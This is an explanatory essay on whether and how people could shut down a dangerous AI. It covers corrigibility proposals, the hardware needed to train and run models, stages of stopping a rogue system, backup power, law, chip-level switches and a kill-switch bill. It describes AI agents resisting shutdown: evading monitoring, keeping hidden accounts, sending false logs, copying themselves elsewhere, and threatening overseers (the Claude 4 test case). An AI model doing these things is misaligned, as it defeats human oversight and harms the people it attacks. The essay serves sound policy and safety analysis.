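Some researchers want to remove an AI's reason to resist being switched off instead of relying on instructions to outweigh it. One approach is to adjust the agent's goal so that it values being off exactly as much as staying on. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary of work by Soares and colleagues, this produces at best an agent that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no particular reason to keep the switch working or to stay on and do its job.

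If people often interrupt a robot when it goes outside, it might learn to avoid going outside, or to avoid people. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that certain learning methods can ignore interruptions, so that the robot learns as if nobody had intervened. According to *The Veto Variable*, this guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and only in the limit of long learning, so it doesn't cover every agent a company might deploy.

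#### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference, and still have none if the law firm offers another hundred pounds a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made them choose law. An agent could likewise lack a preference between short and long runs. It would prefer more facts to fewer within runs of the same length, but no number of extra facts would make it prefer a longer run to a shorter one, so it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences of this kind with the uncertainty of the off-switch game, and requires that blocking a shutdown that people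 want always be worse for the machine than some alternative.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents along these lines in a simple grid where they collect coins. Pressing a button in the grid postpones the end of the game. The researchers measured how evenly an agent divided its choices between the possible lengths, using the formula

neutrality = −Σ Pr(*L*) × log₂ Pr(*L*)

where Pr(*L*) is the probability that the agent chooses a game of length *L*. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. The trained agents were almost perfectly neutral, and they collected nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length they ended up with.

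Thorstad objects that this measure leaves out how much a neutral agent loses. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or two in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets two coins, while a neutral agent averages 1.5. If the long game offered a hundred coins, the ordinary agent would get a hundred and the neutral agent an average of 50.5. The neutral agent would still get the maximum usefulness score, because the researchers compare its result only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. The loss can grow without limit as the long game's reward increases.

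Part of this loss is intended, since the aim is to let people decide how long the agent runs. An operator who wants the hundred coins could choose the longer game in advance. But operators can't foresee every time it would be worth continuing, and an agent that ends half its jobs early would have few customers. An agent that collects coins in a grid is also very different from one built on a language model, whose preferences nobody can set so precisely.

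#### Agents that want to be off

A stranger proposal is to make shutdown the agent's main goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea, which Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, had explored earlier. The agent aims first to shut down and, if it can't, to be helpful. It runs inside a weak layer of containment surrounded by a much stronger one, with a shutdown button between the two. The inner layer is deliberately weak enough for a dangerously capable agent to break out and press the button, while a less capable agent can't reach it and so does helpful work instead.

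The appeal is that nobody has to detect the danger in time, because the more capable the agent is, the sooner it turns itself off. This would address Wiener's worry that people will not know when to use the switch.

Conitzer acknowledges that this could go wrong in several ways. The agent might shut itself down destructively, or first create other powerful systems to make sure that it stays off. If it can manipulate people but can't escape the inner layer, it might use them to reach its goal, which would mean that the inner layer was too strong. After the agent has switched itself off, its owners could study how it got out, or they could make the inner layer a little stronger and start it again. Companies in a race would be tempted to keep strengthening the layer and restarting the agent until the valve no longer worked.

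A safety valve of this kind necessarily reduces performance, because it turns off the most capable systems, which are the ones companies most want to sell. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warranted gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, and that the loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from. These losses matter because a design protects people only if companies adopt it. Thornley warns that if researchers can offer only agents that shut down reliably but do little else, developers may choose agents that are useful and hard to stop.

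## How large and costly today's systems are, and how fast that changes

No design yet guarantees that an agent will accept a shutdown, so people may have to stop one by force. How hard that is depends heavily on how much hardware the agent needs, and today's leading systems need a great deal. Sceptics of the danger find this reassuring, because only a few rich companies can build such systems, in buildings too large to hide. People who fear strong AI think the hardware is unusually large and rare at the moment but won't stay that way, so they want governments to act while systems are still easy to stop.

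Both sides can be right about how large and costly systems are today. They disagree about how long that will last, and the answer is very different for training a model than for running one.

### Training at the frontier

The most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as the run that produced GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The figures come from the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Hardware made up 47% to 67% of the development costs it studied, staff made up most of the rest, and energy made up only 2% to 6%.

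Final training runs account for a small part of what leading AI companies spend on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the runs that produced released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed totals of $141 million and $216 million for this kind of spending when they sold shares to the public. Based on Denain and Wu's percentages, the two companies' final runs cost roughly $32 million and $27 million.

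A company that follows the leaders may therefore pay far less than they did, because it can learn from them which ideas work. Denain and Wu find the evidence for this inconclusive. A company that skips the experiments should devote a larger share of its computing budget to final runs. MiniMax's share was about 23%, compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai's was only 12%.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That spending covers serving customers as well as training. The same report puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

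The largest AI data centres now use as much electricity as a city. San Diego, for example, draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle as the largest by power in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of electrical capacity for its computing hardware (IT power). Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, came second with about 946 megawatts. But Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

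Researchers base these numbers on satellite images, building permits and company statements, and they often infer a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI reckons that about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These methods support the sceptics' case, because if a research group can use them without legal powers, a government could find the sites where companies train frontier models. Most of the hardware is also in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with about 10% for China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

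### Running one copy

Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Leading American companies keep their models' sizes secret, but some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, have about a trillion parameters, which are mostly weights. At one byte (8 bits) each, a trillion parameters take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To run the model at a useful speed, however, an operator has to hold all of them in the accelerators' own fast memory.

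Nvidia's H200 accelerator has about 141 gigabytes of memory, 76% more than the 80 gigabytes of its predecessor, the H100. The model's 1,000 gigabytes would fill 7.1 H200s, so it needs eight, which together hold 1,128 gigabytes and leave a little room for the text the model is working on. Manufacturers usually put eight in one server, and Nvidia gives 10.2 kilowatts as the maximum draw of its own server of this kind. If we allow 12 kilowatts to include a share of the network equipment, one copy of the model needs about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. Colossus 2 has about 79,000 times that much power, and New Carlisle about 86,000 times.

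The server can shrink further if the weights are compressed to about 4 bits each, which operators often do with some loss of quality. The same model would then fit on four or five H200s. Nvidia plans to give its Rubin Ultra accelerator a terabyte of memory, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. One Rubin Ultra could hold the compressed model with plenty of room to spare.

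#### Why the training hardware can run so many copies

For each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model writes, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about three times as much work per token, because the computer must also calculate how to adjust every weight. This gives two standard approximations:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens read

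running operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens written

Training the trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An H200 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 30% of that in practice, so finishing in 100 days would take about 47,000 H200s. The rental prices below use the $1.50 to $3.00 per hour that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip.

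| | Running one copy | Training the model in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H200 accelerators | 8 | about 47,000 |
| Power | about 12 kilowatts | about 70 megawatts |
| Rental cost | $12 to $24 an hour | $170 million to $340 million in total |

The server that easily runs the model would take about 1,600 years to train it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed for both training and running them, but training still takes far more.

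When training ends, the developers have a finished model and 47,000 accelerators. Writing a token takes a third as much computation as training on one, so the same machines could in principle write 60 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 7 million a second. This result doesn't depend on the model's number of parameters. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, the hardware could run nearly 700,000 conversations or agents at once.

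In practice it would support fewer. Chips do less useful work per second when they generate text, and every conversation needs its own memory. If these losses cut the total by two-thirds, about 230,000 agents are left. Each server loads one copy of the weights and uses it for many conversations at once, so the 47,000 accelerators would hold fewer than 6,000 copies, each serving about 40 agents.

A company that has only just managed to train one strong AI could therefore run many copies of it the same day. Assuming large gains in software efficiency, *AI 2027*'s *Compute Forecast* estimated that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that all the accelerator memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once, or up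 to nearly 2 billion agents running on cheap models (Stewart 2026, in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*).

It is much less certain how many human workers such numbers are equivalent to. When Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy, it also tried a simpler method, dividing the company's computing power by an estimate of the brain's. This gave about 100,000 workers, around 500 times fewer than its main method. Epoch AI also noted that current systems can't do many of the tasks people do, however much hardware they have.

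Even a single copy matters when trying to find a system, though. Epoch AI generally lists sites that will draw at least about 100 megawatts when complete, and it warns that smaller ones are harder to find. A site just below that size could hold about 8,000 of the servers in this example, and nobody could pick out a single server from a satellite image.

### How long the leaders keep their lead

Anyone can download an open-weight model, even though few people can train a frontier one, so it matters how long open-weight models take to reach a level first reached by the leading companies' models. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months.

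The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the world's best model was not clearly better. To judge this, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher at least 5% of the time.

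This is a generous test. If an open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the best score rises 8 points in about seven months, which roughly supports the longer lag.

Other measurements fall in the same range. The table includes one from Britain's AI Security Institute, which Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The furniture results and the later cyber results come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

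| Models and test | Lag behind the best closed models | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | May 2026 |
| Open-weight models, cyber ability (AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months | August 2026 |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Open-weight models, cyber ability (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
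| Models that fit on one gaming GPU, several benchmarks | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 |

The lag on the general index averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so it has grown slightly, and these figures don't show open-weight models steadily catching up with the leaders. But if the lag holds steady, anyone will probably be able to download a model within a year that can do whatever the best closed model can do today. In cyber security, the British institute, AISI, describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, but a few months is short, especially compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

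The pattern may not continue up to strong AI. It depends on companies that can afford to train good models, choose to give them away, and can learn from the leading companies. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's report that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. Leading companies could make such copying harder, and a government could forbid the release of the weights of models above some level of ability.

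#### Models on a gaming computer

Many open-weight models still need a server. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming GPU that then cost less than $2,500, could match the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

The researchers first worked out the largest model that fits in the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to about 4 bits, a model takes up 0.54 bytes per parameter, so 40 billion parameters need 21.6 gigabytes. The text in use takes about 7 gigabytes more and other software about 2, for a total of just under 31. They then fitted one trend line to the best scores of models below this limit and another to the best scores of models of any size, and measured how far the first lagged behind the second on average. The lag was 6.3 months on one general index, about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on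 LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

There is no equally careful update, but later scores allow a rough one. According to Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the general index at the end of March 2025 with 144.6 points. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that is small enough to run on the gaming card. It scored 144.9 on the same index, so the lag was about eleven months, near the top of the earlier range. The margin of error is wide, from 141.0 to 151.4, and compressing the model to fit the card could lower its score.

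An agent also needs more memory than these calculations allow for. The researchers assumed that the model would keep about 8,000 tokens of text in memory. At 20,000 tokens, the text alone takes up about 16 gigabytes, which leaves room on the card for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Operators can save memory in other ways, but a model that can chat on a gaming computer may still work poorly as an agent on the same machine.

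### Falling prices and growing capacity

A given level of ability also becomes cheaper to use each year. The price depends on both hardware and software, so it is a good summary of how quickly the two improve together. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. A job that cost $10,000 would cost about $120 after two years at the slower rate, and about one cent at the faster one.

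That range is too wide for a single figure to forecast the cost of strong AI. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, and a company may sell at a loss to gain customers. Models have also been writing longer answers. According to Epoch AI, the average length is growing about fivefold a year for models that reason before they answer. If a task takes five times as many tokens, a lower price per token saves less than it seems to. Even so, Stewart reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history.

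The amount of hardware is also growing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The number of agents the world could run has grown faster. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that 4.6-fold growth with 2.6-fold growth in the chips' raw computing power. The ratio implies that each unit of raw computing power supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

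Most of this hardware probably belongs to or serves someone other than the leading AI companies, according to Epoch AI. Rules that cover only those companies would therefore miss most of the places where a model could run. For now, high demand helps limit spare capacity. Emberson and Sevilla informally estimate in Epoch AI's June 2026 newsletter that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing threefold to fourfold. Someone who wanted to run thousands of agents without permission would compete with paying customers for scarce chips.

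### Why large sites may go on mattering

Several of these trends look more dramatic than they are because benchmarks overstate the abilities of smaller models. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer than the measured one. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on. The comparisons include only models with enough public results, and leading companies don't always release their best models. All of these would make the true gap larger than the measured one. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

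According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.26 gigawatts in 2028. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continue, the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, nearly nine times as much as New Carlisle has now.

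The strongest systems will probably stay in large data centres. Developers use savings in hardware to build better models rather than to spend less. A model usually gets further on a problem when it works for longer or when many copies divide up the work, so whoever has more chips gets more out of the same weights. An AI would also need far more hardware to train a successor than the server it ran on. If an AI has to be the most capable in the world, or run in very large numbers, to be dangerous, the sceptics' argument from size may hold for many years.

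A system can be dangerous without being the strongest. A model that can break into a hospital's computers doesn't lose that ability when a better model comes out, although the hospital may have better defences by then. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. By the same researchers' measure, the model was half a year behind the best closed models at this kind of work.

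The number of organisations that can reach a given level grows for the same reason. Epoch AI projected that the number of models above a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would grow from about 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Regulators who wanted to keep watching a small group would have to keep raising the threshold, and would then stop watching models as capable as those that first worried them. The frontier will probably stay large and visible, as the sceptics say, but strong AI will be at the frontier only when it first appears, and it will need less hardware every year after that.

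### The brain as a lower limit

No one yet knows how little hardware a strong AI might eventually need. The human brain, the one working example of human-level intelligence, runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. The server in the worked example uses 600 times as much, and Colossus 2 uses about 47 million times as much. The brain shows that no law of physics requires human-level intelligence to fill a building.

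Turning this into an estimate for computers is hard, because nobody knows how much of what the brain does is needed for thinking. One method is to count the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between brain cells. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average cell sends a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second, which makes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith used this method among others in a 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

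Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, reached a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He argued that engineers need only run the same kind of learning and planning that brain cells carry out, without simulating the cells themselves, and that a chip can often do this more directly. He thought that 10¹⁴ operations a second, a speed that a good gaming GPU can reach, would probably be about enough for an AI that matched a person in ability and speed. His estimate is a judgement about software that nobody has written, and he presented it as uncertain.

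The true requirement could be much higher. Carlsmith put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ operations a second at just under 10%. That would take about a million H200s at full speed, and Epoch AI's projection for July 2026 gives Colossus 2 the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s. Estimates for a single mind therefore range from a gaming computer to the largest data centre on Earth, with most of the probability towards the small end.

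Both men were also estimating the hardware needed to run such a system, and their estimates may not apply to training one. The brain also learns on very little energy. It uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, while the training run in the worked example would use about 170 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because evolution had already shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and because people can copy a trained model but have to educate every child from the beginning. But if researchers closed much of that gap, training a strong AI would no longer require a site visible from space.

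## Stopping a system whose location is known

The argument that people could unplug a dangerous AI is strongest when the AI runs at one known site and has no copies elsewhere. This case is realistic because the most capable systems still need buildings that are hard to hide. Cutting the servers' power or network connection may stop such a system. Vermeer, who called a local cutoff trivial to build, told Hall that local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far.

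Physical facts support the sceptics. A chip can't run a model without electricity, however capable the model is, and software can't close a circuit breaker that someone has opened by hand and locked. Developers also save the state of a training run at regular intervals, so an operator who cuts the power may lose only hours of work and can restart later from the last saved state.

In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to take two leading models offline. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the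 department lifted the controls later that month. No hardware had to be disconnected. The episode gives the sceptics some support, but Anthropic cooperated and the models did nothing to prevent the suspension.

Vermeer told Hall that a company with a kill switch would have little incentive to use it, because a shutdown disrupts its work and helps its competitors. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that people would have to decide when to use the switch, possibly before they had all the information. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks companies that have not settled their policies in advance "have no prayer".

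### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study led by Brown University political scientist Jeff Colgan, sets out six steps American authorities could take to stop such a system. Each step is more disruptive and less precise than the one before. The study covers only sites in the United States where companies run frontier models, and only cases in which human oversight no longer constrains an AI. It leaves out misuse, because a misused system has an owner whom the authorities can order to stop.

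| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system and detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and cancel its access rights | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts or passwords that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
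| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points and the building's operator | Many private firms must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers outside American jurisdiction |

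A developer can stop one model without cutting off its other customers, whereas a utility cuts off everyone in the building. Colgan and colleagues see signs that monitoring agents and cancelling their access are already becoming less reliable. In tests, agents may have been able to evade monitoring, and agents have obtained and used accounts that their operators didn't know about. An agent with one administrator's password can often create new accounts that may keep working after someone cancels the original password. Developers are also building their own emergency stops, and OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

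Cutting the power matters only if the earlier steps have failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways those steps could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to. The AI may have used the developer's passwords and monitoring against the developer. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control.

It would take very bad luck for all these safeguards to fail by chance. Suppose each of the first five steps fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail together in

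0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one emergency in 100,000. But a capable AI could cause several failures itself, by feeding false data to the people monitoring it, or by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, as Claude 4 threatened its fictional supervisor. If whatever defeats the monitoring also defeats everything after it, the chance of total failure is one in ten. The real figure depends on how much the steps rely on the same people, passwords and software. A guard who can open a breaker by hand adds more protection than a second shutdown program that runs from the same account as the first.

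### An agent in rented space

Officials might quickly ignore legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Colgan and colleagues therefore focus on a smaller emergency, in which a moderately capable system is running at an identifiable location and its developer can't shut it down.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a closed frontier model and trains the model further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs it as an agent in rented space in a colocation data centre, a building that many companies share. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the model's original developer no control over the finished agent or the machines it runs on.

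Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new accounts under the firm's verified billing arrangement, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

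This story is more useful than most stories about rogue AI because its business arrangements are ordinary. It is least plausible in having the agent stay in one building when it has access to hundreds of organisations. Hospitals and utilities rarely own many accelerators, so the agent might have trouble finding somewhere else to run. But Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

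They identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent can be hard to locate even when the company running it is known, because a cloud provider may spread one customer's work over several buildings. Cutting power to a shared building also stops the computers of unrelated tenants.

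### Backup power

Engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails. Batteries take over almost at once and supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The generators can then run as long as someone supplies fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

A utility that cut power to a data centre running a rogue agent might have to wait several days for it to stop, because backup generators can keep the site running. In July 2024 a transmission line failed in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and all the data centres in Fairfax County switched to their backup generators at once. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes the result as a 1.5-gigawatt near-blackout. In the summer of 2025 a fire disabled a substation in neighbouring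 Loudoun County, and the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days.

The 2024 incident also suggests why a grid operator might hesitate. According to Quartz (2026), the grid operator and the local utility had to scramble to prevent widespread blackouts. Power stations must match their output to demand from second to second, and when a large load disappears, they suddenly produce too much. The New Carlisle site has about one gigawatt for its computing hardware alone, so disconnecting it without warning could cause a disturbance of similar size. An operator can avoid this by reducing the load in stages, but that gives some notice to an agent that can see its power supply falling.

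American officials already ask data centres to leave the grid to protect the electricity supply. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators to leave households more power for air conditioning, as Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. Texas legislators passed a law in June 2025 on cutting off large customers such as data centres when demand is excessive, according to GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid* (2025). The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities reserve the right to limit or shut off a data centre's energy during emergencies. All of these measures would protect the electricity supply even if every computer in the building kept running on diesel.

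Some new data centres will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counts 59 with plans to generate their own power from gas turbines, generators or fuel cells. They have a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Local opposition and doubts about reliability may stop some of these projects. At those that go ahead, cutting off grid power would have little effect, so the authorities would have to shut off the fuel or enter the building.

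These difficulties apply to people outside the site. Someone with access to the electrical room can disconnect the servers from the batteries and generators as well as the grid. Colgan and colleagues therefore call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. The most effective option is still an operator who is willing to shut the system down.

### What officials may lawfully do

If the operator is not willing, someone has to compel it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow that it had to stop an escaped AI by cutting its power, neither federal nor state officials "could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Their drafters did not imagine that something happening inside a computing facility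 could endanger people thousands of miles away. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, one of the Energy Department's main emergency powers, is meant for shortages. It lets the department keep electricity flowing by ordering power plants to run and grid operators to connect lines.

Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to disconnect such a system is through the courts. A judge could eventually order it, but Heatmap reports that the group worries an agent might copy itself before the order took effect.

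The phrase "within the law" is an important limit on this finding. Utilities disconnect customers who don't pay and isolate buildings that catch fire, so their crews know how to disconnect a building. A governor who believed that people were dying could give the order and defend it in court afterwards. But the utility manager who took the call would have to decide whether it was genuine, whether the governor had the authority, and whether the other tenants would sue. An agent that can imitate a voice could deliberately add to the confusion. Legislators could remove many of these doubts by stating who may give the order and protecting utilities that obey it, which is much easier than solving alignment.

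Practice would also help. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise rehearses the decision but doesn't test any equipment. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes kill switches for companies, governments and eventually all countries together, with regular drills. Companies might have to shut down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months or face punishment. The group compares this with the hotline between Washington and Moscow, whose operators send test messages every hour. The drills would be worth ten minutes of downtime a year because they would show which operators fail to respond, although they would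 reveal little about a system that was trying to avoid a real shutdown.

### Switches inside the chip

A switch built into the accelerator chip would avoid several of these problems, since it would work in any country and with any power source. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a regular message from the authorities. "Every minute, some message must come in," he said, and without it the system would not operate.

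A keep-alive message is safer than a stop signal, because an AI could block a stop signal by cutting the chip's connection to the outside, whereas cutting off keep-alive messages would stop the chip. To prevent forgery, the authority would digitally sign each message with a secret key, and each chip would hold a matching public key that could check signatures but not produce them. Each message would also include a number that changed every time, so that nobody could replay an old message. For a site with a million chips, one message per chip per minute comes to about 17,000 signatures a second, which a few ordinary servers could handle.

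A licence applies the same idea over a longer interval. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers described one version in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A security module on the chip would check for approved software and a current operating licence, and block the chip if either was missing. They were thinking largely of export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. They noted that many chips, including leading AI chips, already have much of the necessary technology, but manufacturers would have to make it harder for owners to tamper with.

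A shorter licence allows a faster stop but makes the system more vulnerable to outages. If the licence lasts one minute, a chip stops within a minute of the authority refusing to renew it, but any fault that prevents the authority from renewing licences for longer than a minute stops every chip in the system. If it lasts 30 days, the system can survive a fault of nearly 30 days, but a dangerous AI may run for up to 30 days after the authority has decided to stop it.

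A mistake in a licensing system with one-minute messages could therefore do great harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A licensing error could stop much more important computers at once, and the damage would grow as more services came to depend on AI.

Licensing is also vulnerable to theft and sabotage. A person or an AI that stole the secret key could keep a forbidden system running by signing its licences, and an attack that disabled the authority's servers could shut down a country's AI. Engineers can reduce the risk of theft by dividing the power to sign. If there are five keyholders and a licence needs three signatures, a thief has to steal three keys. But if three of the five keyholders go offline together, the other two can't sign new licences and the chips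 stop.

Abuse is harder to prevent by engineering. A government with this power could use it against a newspaper, an opposition party or an ally in a trade dispute, and foreign buyers are aware of this. In the summer of 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. The company denied having any, and David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The warning may still be right, even though Nvidia had sales in China to protect. Dividing the keys among several countries would make abuse less likely, but those countries would have to agree before anyone could stop an AI, which could take much longer than a minute.

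Finally, a chip-level switch doesn't reach chips that people already own. Suppose that every accelerator sold from now on had one, and that the computing power sold kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2024. The older chips' share of all the computing power ever sold would then be about

1/2.5 = 40% after one year

1/2.5² = 16% after two years

1/2.5³ ≈ 6% after three years

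A chip-level switch would soon cover most of the world's computing capacity, including nearly all of the newest and largest sites. It would be much less effective against a single copy of a trillion-parameter model, which can run on eight currently available chips. Chip-level switches are therefore best suited to slowing or stopping large training runs.

### Kill switch laws

American legislators have so far focused on the developer. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down completely. The department would also have to consider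 requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving work that depends on it to an earlier version.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department could revise these definitions annually. The bill exempts systems that a company operates or offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

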